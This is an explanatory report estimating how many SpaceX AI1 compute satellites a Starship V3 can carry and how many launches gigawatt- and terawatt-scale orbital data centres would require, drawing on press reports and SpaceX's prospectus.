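# Starship V3 as the launch vehicle for SpaceX's AI1 satellites

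## The June 2026 plan and the rocket it depends on

AI1 is a solar-powered satellite that the American company SpaceX is designing to run artificial intelligence (AI) chips in orbit. Starship V3, the third version of SpaceX's largest rocket, would carry it there. SpaceX hopes to operate up to a million such satellites in a constellation it calls Starmind. At the scale the company describes, it would have to lift several hundred times more mass into space each year than it does today, so the plan depends on the rocket at least as much as on the satellite.

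Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, presented the design on 8 June 2026 in a 30-minute video on the social network X. He spoke with the host, Dan Huot, and with Ian Dahl, who works on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* covered the video the same evening, and the Singju Post (2026) published a transcript.

SpaceX was days away from its initial public offering (IPO). Quartz reported a planned price of $135 a share and a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and TechSpot (2026) judged the reveal "as much an IPO pitch as a technical roadmap". That seems fair, but US securities law also requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong, so the offering also led SpaceX to give its most guarded account of the plan. In April, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data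 centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) that SpaceX had warned investors that its orbital computing relies on unproven technology and may never make commercial sense.

### The satellite and its factory

SpaceX's *Starmind* page gives few specifications for AI1. The satellite has a wingspan of 70 m and is 20 m tall when unfolded. It supplies its chips with 150 kilowatts (kW) at peak and 120 kW on average. SpaceX also gives a figure of 70 kW per ton of satellite, which implies a mass of roughly two tonnes.

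Builders measure data centres by power because electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run. In the video, Musk compared AI1 to a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Such a rack can draw about 140 kW but almost never does, and Musk considered 120 kW a more realistic working level.

Most of the structure powers and cools that rack. Musk assumed that each square metre of solar array yields 250 watts and that each square metre of radiator sheds about 1,400 watts of heat. Dividing 150 kW by those figures gives 600 square metres of array and 107 of radiator, close to the 110 square metres of radiator that TechSpot reported. The satellite has to fold up for launch because, when open, it is wider than Starship's upper stage is tall.

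Musk called the design a draft. He and Dahl stressed that its solar arrays and radiators are larger versions of parts SpaceX had already developed for Starlink V3, its next internet satellite, and that AI1 needs none of Starlink's complicated antennas. This argument is reasonable for the individual parts, but nobody had yet run a data centre of this kind in space. Howell described the whole idea as mostly notional in *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* (2026).

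SpaceX plans to build the satellites in Bastrop, Texas, where it already makes Starlink terminals. The new factory, Gigasat, would have about a million square metres of floor space on 1,000 acres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026). It would make solar cells, circuit boards and finished satellites. In June SpaceX had started building the solar plant but not the satellite plant. Musk expected both to run at "some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027.

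AI1 would fly about 600 km up in low Earth orbit, the region below roughly 2,000 km where the Starlink satellites also circle. SpaceX wants a sun-synchronous orbit (SSO), which passes close to the poles. The plane of this orbit turns by about one degree a day, matching Earth's movement around the Sun, so its angle to the sunlight stays the same. If the satellite follows the line between day and night, it rarely enters Earth's shadow and its solar array can work almost continuously.

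SSO gives the satellites steady light, but a rocket can carry less cargo there than to an easier low orbit. A rocket heading towards the poles doesn't get the push from Earth's rotation that one heading east does.

### Why orbit, and why mass is the obstacle

SpaceX's case for putting data centres in orbit is mainly about electricity. In the prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company argues that demand from data centres is outrunning supply, with US power generation growing by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025. A solar array in space can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as one on Earth, because it isn't limited by night, weather or the atmosphere. SpaceX adds that waste heat can radiate into space without the chillers and cooling towers used on the ground, and that energy costs next to nothing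 once the satellite is in orbit. The extra energy per panel is an advantage only if launching the panel costs less than installing extra panels and batteries on the ground.

This is why SpaceX lists mass to orbit among the plan's limiting factors. Musk named it first in the video, before solar power and chips. The weight of a server rack hardly matters on the ground, but a rocket has to carry every kilogram of a satellite's chips, panels, radiators and frame to orbit.

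SpaceX estimates in its prospectus that launching 100 gigawatts (GW) of computing a year would mean taking about one million tonnes to orbit annually, assuming satellites with over 100 kW per tonne, compared with AI1's 70. In 2025 the company delivered 2,213 tonnes in 170 launches, nearly all by Falcon 9, or about 13 tonnes per launch. A million tonnes is about 450 times the 2025 total and, at 13 tonnes per launch, would take more than 200 launches a day.

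Another drawback of Falcon 9 is that SpaceX recovers only the first stage and has to build a new upper stage for every flight. Starship is the only rocket SpaceX has named for launching AI1, and the company wants to recover the whole vehicle. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that AI satellites "at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without it, the company believes Starship could still launch some early AI satellites, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

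### Starship V3

Starship stands 124 m tall and 9 m wide and consists of two stacked stages, each with its own tanks and engines. The lower stage, Super Heavy, powers the first part of the climb and then drops away, so the upper stage doesn't carry its empty tanks to orbit. The upper stage holds the cargo. SpaceX often calls this stage Starship too, but engineers and reporters commonly call it Ship.

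Both stages burn liquid methane with liquid oxygen in an engine named Raptor. The figures below come from SpaceX's *Starship* page.

| | Super Heavy (lower stage) | Ship (upper stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 72 m | 52 m |
| Engines | 33 Raptors | 6 Raptors, 3 of them built for use in vacuum |
| Propellant | 3,650 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |
| Thrust | 8,240 tonnes-force | 1,614 tonnes-force |

A rocket's payload is the mass of cargo it delivers to a stated orbit. SpaceX gives Starship V3's payload as "100+" tonnes with both stages returning, which is about 2% of the mass of its 5,250 tonnes of propellant. The margin is thin, and any extra weight in the Ship's tanks, engines or heat shield reduces the payload by the same amount. Musk said in the video that Earth's strong gravity and thick atmosphere make a fully reusable rocket "just barely possible".

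One hundred tonnes is also a design figure. In the prospectus, SpaceX defines payload capacity as a theoretical number from computer simulations and warns that actual capacity varies with the orbit, the vehicle and the state of the atmosphere. An older SpaceX page, *Service to Earth Orbit, Moon, Mars and Beyond*, gave 100 to 150 tonnes for a slightly smaller rocket, but the company no longer gives the upper figure.

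V3 first flew in May 2026. It is only about 1.5 m taller than the previous version, according to SatNews (2026), and most of the changes are less visible. Both stages now use the Raptor 3 engine, which doesn't need the separate protective shroud its predecessor did. SatNews reports a vehicle-wide saving of about one ton per engine. A tonne saved on the Ship allows another tonne of cargo because the Ship goes all the way to orbit, while a tonne saved on Super Heavy, which turns back early, adds only a fraction of that. The Ship's propellant capacity also grew from 1,500 to 1,600 tonnes.

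Several other changes are meant to help SpaceX recover the booster intact. Super Heavy steers its fall with grid fins, metal lattices that stick out into the airflow. V3 has three of them instead of the four on earlier boosters, and each is 50% larger and has new points for the launch tower to hold, according to Payload's *SpaceX Launches Starship V3 for the First Time*. SpaceX also moved the fins down the booster, further from the Ship's exhaust, according to Space Connect. SpaceX used to discard the structure between the stages but has redesigned it for reuse.

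A new fuel line inside Super Heavy feeds the 33 engines and allows them all to light at once. PBS's *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight* compares the pipe's size to that of a Falcon 9 first stage. The Ship gained a faster satellite dispenser, which SpaceX nicknames PEZ after the sweets, and docking ports for taking on propellant in space. Trips to the Moon and Mars need that refuelling, but launching AI1, which stays close to Earth, does not.

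### One mission from liftoff to tower catch

Starship's 15th test flight, on 13 and 14 November 2026, carried Starlink satellites and went through nearly all the steps an AI1 launch would involve. This account follows Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026).

The rocket lifted off on a Friday afternoon from Starbase, SpaceX's launch site on the Texas coast. Super Heavy's engines push the whole stack through the thickest air during the first few minutes. The Ship then lights its own engines while the booster is still attached, a step called hot staging. This keeps the rocket accelerating through the separation but blasts the top of the booster with hot exhaust.

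Super Heavy is then supposed to turn round, fire some of its engines to fly back towards Starbase, and slow to a near hover beside the launch tower, where two mechanical arms close on it. SpaceX calls this a tower catch. Landing legs would be simpler, but Musk said they were left off because of their weight. On this flight, SpaceX diverted the booster after separation and it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

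The Ship carried on, fired its engines to enter orbit and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. AI1 satellites would be folded when they left the Ship and would spread their arrays afterwards.

The Ship then coasted for more than 20 hours before beginning its return. An orbiting spacecraft must wait to return to its launch site until Earth's rotation brings the site back under its path. It cannot carry another payload while it waits.

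The Ship relit one Raptor and slowed just enough to drop out of orbit. The atmosphere then did most of the braking as the Ship fell broadside to the air, with a heat shield protecting the exposed side. Over the Gulf it made a final turn towards the coast, then lit three engines and flipped upright. The tower's arms caught it about 22.5 hours after liftoff. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) confirms that no tower had caught a Ship before.

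Catching a stage is only part of reuse. Full reuse means recovering both stages and flying them again with little repair in between. Musk treats doing this quickly as a separate and harder goal. He wants a rocket that goes from the tower's arms back onto the launch stand and flies again without refurbishment or lengthy inspection, as an airliner does.

The reason for the hurry is launch cadence, the number of launches in a given time. SpaceX launched 170 times in 2025, or about once every two days. Starship was flying every few months when Howell wrote in June, and Musk talks of eventually flying it more than once an hour. The mass a rocket delivers in a year is its payload multiplied by its number of launches, so a very large rocket that seldom flies would not solve SpaceX's problem.

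### Gigawatts and gigawatts per year

SpaceX's targets for computing in orbit are easy to misread because two different quantities have similar units. The annual addition, in GW per year, is the computing power that SpaceX launches in one year, and it determines how many rockets have to fly. Standing capacity, in GW, is the power of all the satellites working in orbit at one moment, which is closer to what a customer means by the size of a data centre.

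Musk's targets in the video were for capacity added each year. He aimed for an "annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" by the end of 2027, 10 GW a year about a year later, then perhaps 100 GW a year, and eventually a terawatt (1,000 GW) a year. He asked viewers to take the dates "with a grain of salt". An annualized rate is a weaker target than a yearly total, because it extrapolates the pace of a short period to twelve months. SpaceX could claim a rate of 1 GW per year after launching only 83 megawatts in a single month.

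Press reports have blurred the distinction between total capacity and an annual rate. Tom's Hardware wrote that SpaceX was aiming for 1 GW of orbital "capacity" by the end of 2027, and elsewhere in the same article for 1 GW per year. A total of 1 GW would require thousands of working satellites in orbit by that date, while one busy month could be enough to reach an annual rate of 1 GW.

How the two quantities relate depends on how long a satellite lasts. Suppose SpaceX launches 100 GW every year and each satellite works for five years, a lifetime chosen here only to make the sum easy. Standing capacity climbs by 100 GW a year until it reaches 500 GW. After that it stays level, because each year's launches merely replace the satellites that are wearing out. In general:

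standing capacity, once level = annual addition × satellite lifetime

If each satellite lasts five years, keeping one terawatt in orbit requires launching 200 GW every year. If SpaceX launched one terawatt per year, which is Musk's long-term aim, the total in orbit would level off at five terawatts.

A million AI1 satellites, the number SpaceX has asked permission to launch, would have a total capacity of 120 GW at 120 kW each. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would launch that much in a little over 14 months. The larger targets therefore require either satellites much more powerful than AI1 or a constellation of well over a million.

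In the video, Musk described a terawatt per year as twice the current electricity consumption of the United States. This compares an annual addition with a level of use. US consumption stays at roughly 500 GW from year to year, while SpaceX would add a terawatt every year.

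## How many AI1 satellites one Starship V3 can carry

Based on SpaceX's figures, one Starship V3 could carry about 46 AI1 satellites. This estimate divides the rocket's 100-tonne payload by a satellite mass of about 2.1 tonnes, but both numbers are uncertain. Starship has so far carried roughly half that payload to orbit, and SpaceX's specifications for AI1 don't include its mass, which has to be estimated from the satellite's power.

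### The mass of one satellite

The calculation starts from the 70 kW per ton that SpaceX gives for AI1, a ratio known as specific power:

satellite mass = compute power ÷ specific power

SpaceX does not state whether its power-to-mass ratio, equivalent to 14.3 kg per kilowatt, uses peak or average power. If it uses the 150 kW peak rating, the satellite's mass is 2.14 tonnes, or 17.9 kg per kilowatt of average power. If it uses the 120 kW average, the mass is 1.71 tonnes.

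The heavier figure is safer for planning. A company has a reason to use peak power in a specification sheet because it gives a more flattering ratio, and the 150 kW peak also matches the solar array's rating. However, SpaceX seems to use average power for the whole constellation, since Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives 120 GW for a million satellites, or 120 kW each. A smaller doubt is whether "ton" means an American short ton (907 kg), which would reduce 2.14 tonnes to 1.94.

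The design has also changed since June. On 16 July Musk raised AI1's average power to about 160 kW and its peak to about 250 kW, with batteries helping to supply the peak, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026). The extra power would let the satellite run NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer rack of 72 GPUs. In August NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use an optimised version of that system.

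Musk gave new power figures for AI1 but no new mass. At 70 kW per tonne, the average power of 160 kW implies a mass of 2.3 tonnes, and the peak of 250 kW implies 3.6 tonnes. The 3.6-tonne estimate is probably too high, because a battery that covers short peaks weighs much less than the solar panels needed to supply the same power continuously. If the satellite weighs 2.3 tonnes, SpaceX could quote 109 kW of peak power per tonne. That is more than the 100 kW per tonne SpaceX assumes in its prospectus for the largest targets, even though sustained computing would have risen by only a third. Specific power is therefore useful for estimating launches only when it is based on average power.

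### What has to fit into two tonnes

The computer is the only part of the satellite with a reported mass. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, which it designed with SpaceX as the space version of the Vera Rubin rack. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, put its mass at about half a tonne, a third that of the racks on the ground, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). TechSpot said it was unclear whether this figure included the radiators and solar arrays.

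The one-third target probably doesn't apply to the whole satellite. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) applies it only to the compute package, a compact assembly of 18 compute blades and nine switch blades with no cables between them. SpaceX supplies the arrays, cooling and communications, according to Faisal's *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (2026).

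Subtracting the computer's half tonne from 2.14 tonnes leaves 1.64 tonnes for the rest of the spacecraft. A complete Starlink V3 satellite weighs roughly 1.9 tonnes, according to Converge Digest. AI1 without its computer would therefore have to weigh less than a Starlink V3, even though its arrays and radiators are larger. The Starlink antennas that AI1 omits may account for much of the difference.

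Most of the 1.64 tonnes has to go on about 600 square metres of solar array and 110 square metres of radiator. If the frame, batteries, thrusters, propellant, pumps and laser links together take 400 kg, an allowance chosen here for illustration, the arrays and radiators have 1.24 tonnes between them. That is 1.75 kg per square metre, including hinges and booms, which is less than the 2.7 kg per square metre of a plain aluminium sheet one millimetre thick.

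A flexible solar array can be very light, but a radiator full of liquid is harder to lighten. AI1's radiator has redundant pumping loops and micrometeoroid shielding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, because a small puncture could drain the coolant and end the satellite's working life. At 5 kg per square metre, the radiator would weigh 550 kg, and the array would then have to weigh less than 1.2 kg per square metre.

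The radiator's area also depends on how hot it runs. In a vacuum it can lose heat only by radiating it, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

power radiated per square metre of surface = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. AI1 must radiate about 1,360 watts per square metre to shed 150 kW from 110 square metres of panel. If both faces radiate and ε is 0.9, the panels have to average about 67°C. With only one face radiating, they would need to average about 131°C, which is too hot for coolant returning to the chips. Sunlight and heat from Earth raise both temperatures, so the satellite has to keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun.

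The International Space Station's radiators reject far less heat per square metre. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 70 kW from 422 square metres, or 166 watts per square metre. At that rate, AI1 would need about 900 square metres of radiator. The comparison is a little unfair to SpaceX because the station's radiators run much colder, but it shows how much AI1's low mass depends on hot, compact panels that nobody has flown on this scale.

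The 400 kg also has to include batteries. At 600 km, even a satellite that follows the line between day and night passes through Earth's shadow for about three months of the year, around one solstice. During those months, each 97-minute orbit includes up to 20 minutes of darkness. Running 120 kW of chips for 20 minutes takes 40 kilowatt-hours, or about 200 kg of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. SpaceX could save most of that weight by slowing the chips while the satellite is in shadow.

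None of this rules out 70 kW per ton, but it leaves little room for the weight that new spacecraft usually gain between design and launch. A satellite with twice the mass that figure implies, 4.3 tonnes, would allow 4.8 kg per square metre for arrays and radiators on the same assumptions. It seems quite possible that an early model would weigh that much. At three times the mass, 6.4 tonnes, the allowance would be 7.8 kg per square metre, but SpaceX would have to miss its target badly to build a satellite that heavy.

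Chip failures would raise the effective mass further. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that orbital data centres may need about 38% more non-compute hardware over five years because nobody can replace failed chips. When a chip fails, its share of the panels and radiators goes unused. Adding 38% to AI1's 1.64 tonnes of non-compute mass means about 0.6 tonnes more for every satellite's worth of working computing, which lowers 70 kW per ton to about 54.

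### Payload claimed and payload flown

SpaceX says V3 is meant to carry 100 tonnes or more to orbit, but does not specify the orbit's altitude or direction. Fortune (2026) wrote "up to 100 metric tons", which treats SpaceX's minimum as a maximum. The same article put the previous version, V2, at 35 tonnes.

That 35 tonnes is a reason for caution about SpaceX's payload figures. SpaceX's older page gave 100 to 150 tonnes for a rocket 123 m tall, which is V2's height according to New Space Economy, but the vehicle SpaceX built at that size fell short by a factor of about three. V3 should still do much better than V2.

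Starship could carry more if SpaceX didn't recover it. A booster that doesn't fly home can burn all its propellant on the way up, and a Ship that doesn't return needs no heat shield, flaps or landing propellant. SpaceX's older page gave 250 tonnes for this case, but its current one gives no figure. New Space Economy reports company and independent estimates of 180 to 200 tonnes for V3, enough to lift 84 to 93 satellites of 2.14 tonnes each. SpaceX would lose both stages and their 39 engines on every such flight, and in its prospectus it rules that out as a way to launch AI satellites at scale.

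The best evidence of what V3 can lift is the Starlink satellites it has carried. According to CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*, Starship reached orbit for the first time on Flight 14, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Flight 15 carried another 26 in November. At 1.9 tonnes each, 26 satellites weigh 49.4 tonnes, about half the advertised payload and as much as 23 AI1 satellites.

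The estimate is rough, because Converge Digest published the satellite's weight before any had flown. It also leaves out racks or other equipment that SpaceX counts as cargo. V3 may be able to lift more than 49 tonnes. SpaceX may have kept the load light on its first orbital flights to leave spare propellant, and it plans eventually to launch 60 Starlink V3 satellites at a time, which would weigh 114 tonnes. But neither orbital flight brought back both stages, so Starship has not yet shown that it can lift even 49 tonnes with full reuse.

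SpaceX has been increasing Starship's payload by putting more stress on the rocket during the climb. On Flight 13 in July, it planned to release 20 Starlink V3 satellites on a suborbital path, about 38 tonnes by the same calculation. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026) reported that the rocket would meet higher air pressure during the climb than on earlier flights, which strains the heat-shield tiles but increases the payload. The payload increases because a rocket that gains speed sooner uses less propellant holding itself up against gravity. The tiles have to survive the climb and then protect the Ship on the way down, so carrying more cargo can mean more repairs between flights.

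### The cost of a sun-synchronous orbit

AI1's orbit reduces the payload, and SpaceX has not given a figure for the loss. A rough estimate is possible from the speeds involved.

Starbase lies at about 26° north, where Earth's surface moves east at roughly 420 metres per second. A rocket heading due east starts with that speed and has to add about 7.4 km/s to reach the 7.8 km/s of a low orbit. SSO at 600 km crosses the equator at about 98°, slightly past a right angle, so the rocket has to fly a little west of due south or due north. It must cancel its initial eastward motion, which raises the speed it has to add to about 7.9 km/s. Gravity and air resistance add similar amounts to both totals, so the difference stays at about 0.5 km/s.

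The rocket equation converts this into cargo:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass before the burn ÷ mass after it)

A Starship that could carry 100 tonnes on the easterly route would carry 60 to 70 tonnes towards the poles, which takes an extra 0.5 km/s. This estimate assumes an exhaust speed of 3.6 km/s, 1,600 tonnes of propellant in the Ship, and a Ship that weighs 120 to 170 tonnes without cargo when it reaches orbit, including the propellant it keeps for landing. The extra 0.5 km/s then reduces the total mass that reaches orbit by about 15%, or 30 to 40 tonnes. All of that reduction has to come from the cargo because the Ship can't shed any of its structure.

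Those losses are large for a modest change in speed because the Ship is heavy. Falcon 9's small, disposable upper stage makes up a much smaller share of the mass that reaches orbit, so the same 15% reduction takes a smaller share of its payload. The Starship estimate could still be too pessimistic, because no deduction is needed if SpaceX's figure of "more than 100 metric tonnes" already assumed a polar orbit.

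Altitude has a smaller effect on how much the Ship can carry. Climbing from a circular orbit at 200 km to one at 600 km takes another 0.23 km/s, which would reduce the Ship's cargo by roughly 15 tonnes. SpaceX can avoid most of that loss by releasing the satellites low and raising them with their own thrusters, as it does with the Starlink V3 satellites. Electric thrusters are slow but use only a few tens of kilograms of propellant for such a climb. The Ship also needs less propellant to return from a lower orbit.

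The launch site is a more difficult problem. Every Starship so far has launched from Starbase, where the direct southern route to SSO crosses Mexico and the northern one crosses the United States. SpaceX would need permission to fly over one of them, or Starship could head out over the Gulf and turn later, which uses more propellant. Falcon 9 reaches polar orbits from Vandenberg in California, which has open ocean to the south, and has also reached them from Florida on a path that crosses Cuba. SpaceX also plans to launch Starship from Florida, which looks like the easier route for AI1.

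### Satellites per launch

Each number in the table is one of three payloads divided by one of four satellite masses, rounded down to a whole satellite. The two lighter masses are calculated from SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton, and the two heavier ones are two and three times the 2.14-tonne mass.

| Payload | 1.71 t each | 2.14 t each | 4.3 t each | 6.4 t each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 t, SpaceX's design figure | 58 | 46 | 23 | 15 |
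| 60–70 t, rough estimate for SSO | 35–40 | 28–32 | 14–16 | 9–10 |
| 49.4 t, estimated load on Flights 14 and 15 | 28 | 23 | 11 | 7 |

The bottom row assumes that Starship could carry the same load to SSO, which it has not tried. For a first operational AI1 launch, about 30 satellites looks more realistic than 46, and fewer if the satellite gets heavier. SpaceX could reach 46 or more later by improving the rocket, as it did over many years with Falcon 9.

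All these counts assume that the satellites fit. Tom's Hardware also reported that SpaceX plans to carry 60 Starlink V3 satellites per flight, which is a useful guide to the space available. If a folded AI1 takes up no more room than a Starlink V3, 60 would fit and mass would set the limit at 46. Space would become the tighter limit only if a folded AI1 were more than about 1.3 times as bulky as a Starlink V3.

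SpaceX has not published AI1's folded size, but the Ship's dimensions give an idea of the space available. Chilled methane and oxygen, in the proportions Raptor burns, weigh about 0.87 tonnes per cubic metre. The Ship's 1,600 tonnes of propellant therefore fill about 1,840 cubic metres, or 29 m of the 9 m-wide hull. That leaves 23 m of the Ship's length for the engines, the cargo bay and the tapering nose.

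If 12 m of the payload bay's length is usable at full width, a square stack would have about 490 cubic metres, or 10.6 for each of 46 satellites, because it can cover at most 64% of a round hull's floor. A 600-square-metre solar array folded into one-centimetre layers takes up 6 cubic metres, and a 110-square-metre radiator in two-centimetre panels takes up another 2.2. The computer takes up perhaps half a cubic metre, which leaves about 2 cubic metres for everything else.

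On these assumptions, the Ship would be nearly full when it reached its weight limit. Flying without reuse would therefore add few satellites, because 84 of them would have less than 6 cubic metres each. Space would also limit the number of lighter satellites. SpaceX wants to raise specific power from 70 to over 100 kW per tonne, but each kilowatt would still need about 4 square metres of array. SpaceX has to make the panels fold thinner as well as weigh less to carry more computing per launch.

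The satellites' folded shape also affects how many fit. The PEZ dispenser stacks flat Starlink satellites and pushes them out one at a time through a slot in the Ship's side. AI1's wings span 70 m when open, so each wing has to fold into at least four lengths to fit a hull 9 m wide, and the folded satellite, including its half-tonne computer, has to pass through the slot. A thicker satellite would need a taller slot, and SpaceX would have to strengthen the hull around it, adding weight to a stage that has to survive re-entry.

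## How many launches a gigawatt or a terawatt needs

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take about 143 Starship V3 launches, or one every two and a half days for a year. A terawatt would take about 143,000 launches, or one every 3.7 minutes for a year. Both counts use SpaceX's figures for the satellite and the rocket, and most of the needed corrections would raise the counts.

The formula is short:

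launches per year = annual addition ÷ (specific power × payload)

The computing power that one launch delivers is the specific power multiplied by the payload. At 70 kW per tonne and 100 tonnes, that is 7 megawatts (MW). The mass of a single satellite doesn't affect the result, because a rocket loaded to its weight limit delivers the same power in a few large satellites as in many small ones. But a rocket can carry only whole satellites, and 46 of them with a peak of 150 kW each come to 6.9 MW, which raises the number of launches per gigawatt from 143 to 145.

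One gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites with a total mass of 14,300 tonnes. To launch that many in a year, SpaceX would have to build 128 a week. Universe Today put the output of SpaceX's existing Starlink factory at roughly 70 a week. SpaceX added about a gigawatt of computing capacity on the ground in the year to June 2026. On the company's 4 August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026), its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, reported 1.4 GW, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Musk expected the total to be closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW by the end of 2027. Adding 6 GW in orbit in one year, instead of on the ground, would take about 860 launches.

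Each of Musk's later targets is ten times the one before:

- 10 GW a year needs about 1,430 launches, or four a day.
- 100 GW a year needs about 14,300 launches, or 39 a day.
- A terawatt a year needs about 143,000 launches, or 390 a day.

Launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take about 390 Starship launches a day, slightly more than the number of daily departures from London's Gatwick airport. Each Starship burns 5,250 tonnes of propellant, so those launches would consume about 750 million tonnes of methane and oxygen a year. The methane alone would equal roughly a fifth of US natural gas production.

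### Average power, payload and satellite mass

The figure of 143 launches is based on each satellite's peak power. At AI1's average of 120 kW, a gigawatt takes 8,300 satellites. If each weighs 2.14 tonnes, specific power falls to 56 kW per tonne and the number of launches rises to 179. Average power better indicates how much work the satellites can do, but companies usually rate data centres on the ground by a measure closer to peak power.

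The July redesign may close this gap. If the 160 kW version that BASENOR reported weighs 2.3 tonnes, a gigawatt of average power again takes about 143 launches.

The table applies the formula to several combinations of satellite and rocket. "AI1" means the June design at 2.14 tonnes.

| Case | kW per tonne | Payload | Launches for 1 GW | Launches a day for 100 GW a year | Launches a day for 1 TW a year |
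|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI1, peak power | 70 | 100 t | 143 | 39 | 391 |
| AI1, peak power | 70 | 50 t | 286 | 78 | 783 |
| AI1, peak power | 70 | 200 t | 71 | 20 | 196 |
| AI1, average power | 56 | 100 t | 179 | 49 | 489 |
| AI1, average power | 56 | 65 t | 275 | 75 | 753 |
| AI1, average power | 56 | 50 t | 357 | 98 | 978 |
| Satellite twice as heavy, average power | 28 | 100 t | 357 | 98 | 978 |
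| Satellite twice as heavy, average power | 28 | 65 t | 549 | 151 | 1,505 |
| SpaceX's long-term satellite on V3 | 100 | 100 t | 100 | 27 | 274 |
| SpaceX's long-term satellite on a larger Starship | 100 | 200 t | 50 | 14 | 137 |

Doubling the satellite's mass has the same effect on the number of launches as halving the payload, and the two effects multiply. If the satellites were twice as heavy as planned and the rocket could carry only 65 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit, each gigawatt of average power would need 549 launches, almost four times the headline figure. Neither assumption is extreme for a first model.

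For the first gigawatt, about 275 launches seems more realistic than 143. The higher figure assumes that SpaceX meets its mass target, that the polar orbit reduces the payload by about a third, and that customers care about average power. The 50-tonne rows use a payload close to what Starship carried on its two orbital flights in 2026.

The 200-tonne rows describe a rocket that doesn't exist yet. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it is designing later generations of Starship to carry twice V3's payload. These rockets would need more room as well as more lift, since 46 folded AI1 satellites might already nearly fill the cargo bay.

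### SpaceX's million tonnes

SpaceX published its own version of this calculation in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces the announcement, in which SpaceX said that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton generating 100 kW of computing power, would add 100 GW a year. AI1, which SpaceX presented four months later, provides 70 kW per tonne, so a million tonnes would add 70 GW of peak power, or 56 GW of average power. To add 100 GW a year with AI1, SpaceX would have to launch 1.43 million tonnes annually based on peak power, or 1.79 million based on average power.

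The same announcement describes a launch every hour with 200 tons on board. That makes 8,760 launches and 1.75 million tons a year, enough for 175 GW at 100 kW per ton. V3 rockets carrying AI1 satellites on the same hourly schedule would add 61 GW a year.

In its June prospectus, SpaceX changed 100 kW per ton to "over 100 kilowatts" and added that the million tonnes would require "thousands of launches per year". A million tonnes would take 10,000 launches at V3's 100 tonnes each, or 5,000 at the larger Starship's 200 tonnes. Most people would not call 10,000 "thousands", so the phrase fits the larger Starship better than the one SpaceX is flying. In August, Johnsen also spoke of building infrastructure for thousands of Starship launches a year. With AI1, even 10,000 V3 launches would add only about 70 GW.

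The 100 kW per tonne is the more difficult assumption. A 150 kW satellite at that ratio would weigh 1.5 tonnes. If its computer still weighed half a tonne, everything else would have to fit into one tonne, compared with 1.64 tonnes on AI1. SpaceX would have to cut the mass of the arrays, radiators, frame and batteries by about 39%, in a design that already has little mass to spare. A lighter computer would help, and a larger satellite might too, because some parts, such as the navigation equipment and laser links, need not grow in proportion to its power. Until SpaceX shows how it would do this, AI1's 70 kW per tonne is the better basis for counting launches, even for the 100 GW target.

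### Replacing satellites that wear out

These counts exclude replacement satellites. In its prospectus, SpaceX warns that it can't easily repair or upgrade computers in orbit and must launch replacements periodically as satellites reach the end of their useful lives. The merger announcement's claim that the satellites would have no ongoing operational or maintenance needs is true only in the sense that technicians wouldn't visit them.

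How often SpaceX must replace the satellites depends on their lifetime, which its published specifications for AI1 don't include. Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) assumes roughly five years, the expected lifetime of the GPUs, and calculates that SpaceX would retire about 200,000 of a million satellites each year. Five years may be slightly too long, since SpaceX tells investors that its satellites have an "inherently shorter" useful life than the computing systems they host.

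If AI1 satellites last five years, maintaining a constellation of a million of them, or 120 GW, means replacing 200,000 a year. Those replacements weigh about 429,000 tonnes and would fill 4,300 Starship V3 launches a year, or 12 a day.

To maintain a terawatt in orbit, SpaceX would have to launch 200 GW of satellites every year. That would take about 28,600 launches a year, or 78 a day, carrying a total of 2.9 million tonnes annually. If the terawatt is measured as average power, the rate rises to 98 launches a day.

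The number of launches depends as much on how long the satellites last as on Starship's payload. Maintaining a terawatt of peak power would take 47,600 launches a year if satellites lasted three years, or 14,300 if they lasted ten. But SpaceX may not want a ten-year satellite, because its chips would be far behind newer ones by the end. The operator of a data centre on the ground can replace old computers and keep the building, power supply and cooling. To replace a half-tonne computer in orbit, SpaceX also has to launch 1.64 tonnes of new arrays, radiators and other equipment.

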